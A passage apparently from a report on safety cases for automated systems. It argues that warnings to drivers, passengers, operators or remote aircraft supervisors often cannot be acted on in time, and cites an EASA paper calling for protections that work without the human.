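Sometimes the user has too little time to act. If the car takes 3.5 seconds to detect the fog and display "Brake now", the driver has 1.5 seconds left. Drivers in the heartbeat experiment needed more than two seconds on average, so the safety case shouldn't rely on the driver to brake in time. The car has to brake by itself, or drive slowly enough in poor visibility to give the driver more time.

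In other cases the user has time to respond to a warning but no way to do so. A passenger in a driverless taxi without pedals may read "front camera limited by fog" but can't change the car's speed. An operator who learns that a tank's temperature reading is unreliable can't cool the tank if its only valve is under automatic control. A stop button, which Article 14 lists as one means of intervening, is of limited use in an aircraft because the aircraft can't stop in the air.

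The driver in thick fog has the controls but no better view than the camera. A warning can support the claim that this driver will slow down, but not that the driver will steer around a vehicle hidden by the fog. Similarly, a supervisor of several remote aircraft may have all the necessary controls but be busy with another aircraft when a warning appears.

EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. If they can't, the safety case needs a protection that works without the user, such as a second sensor that can trigger the brakes.
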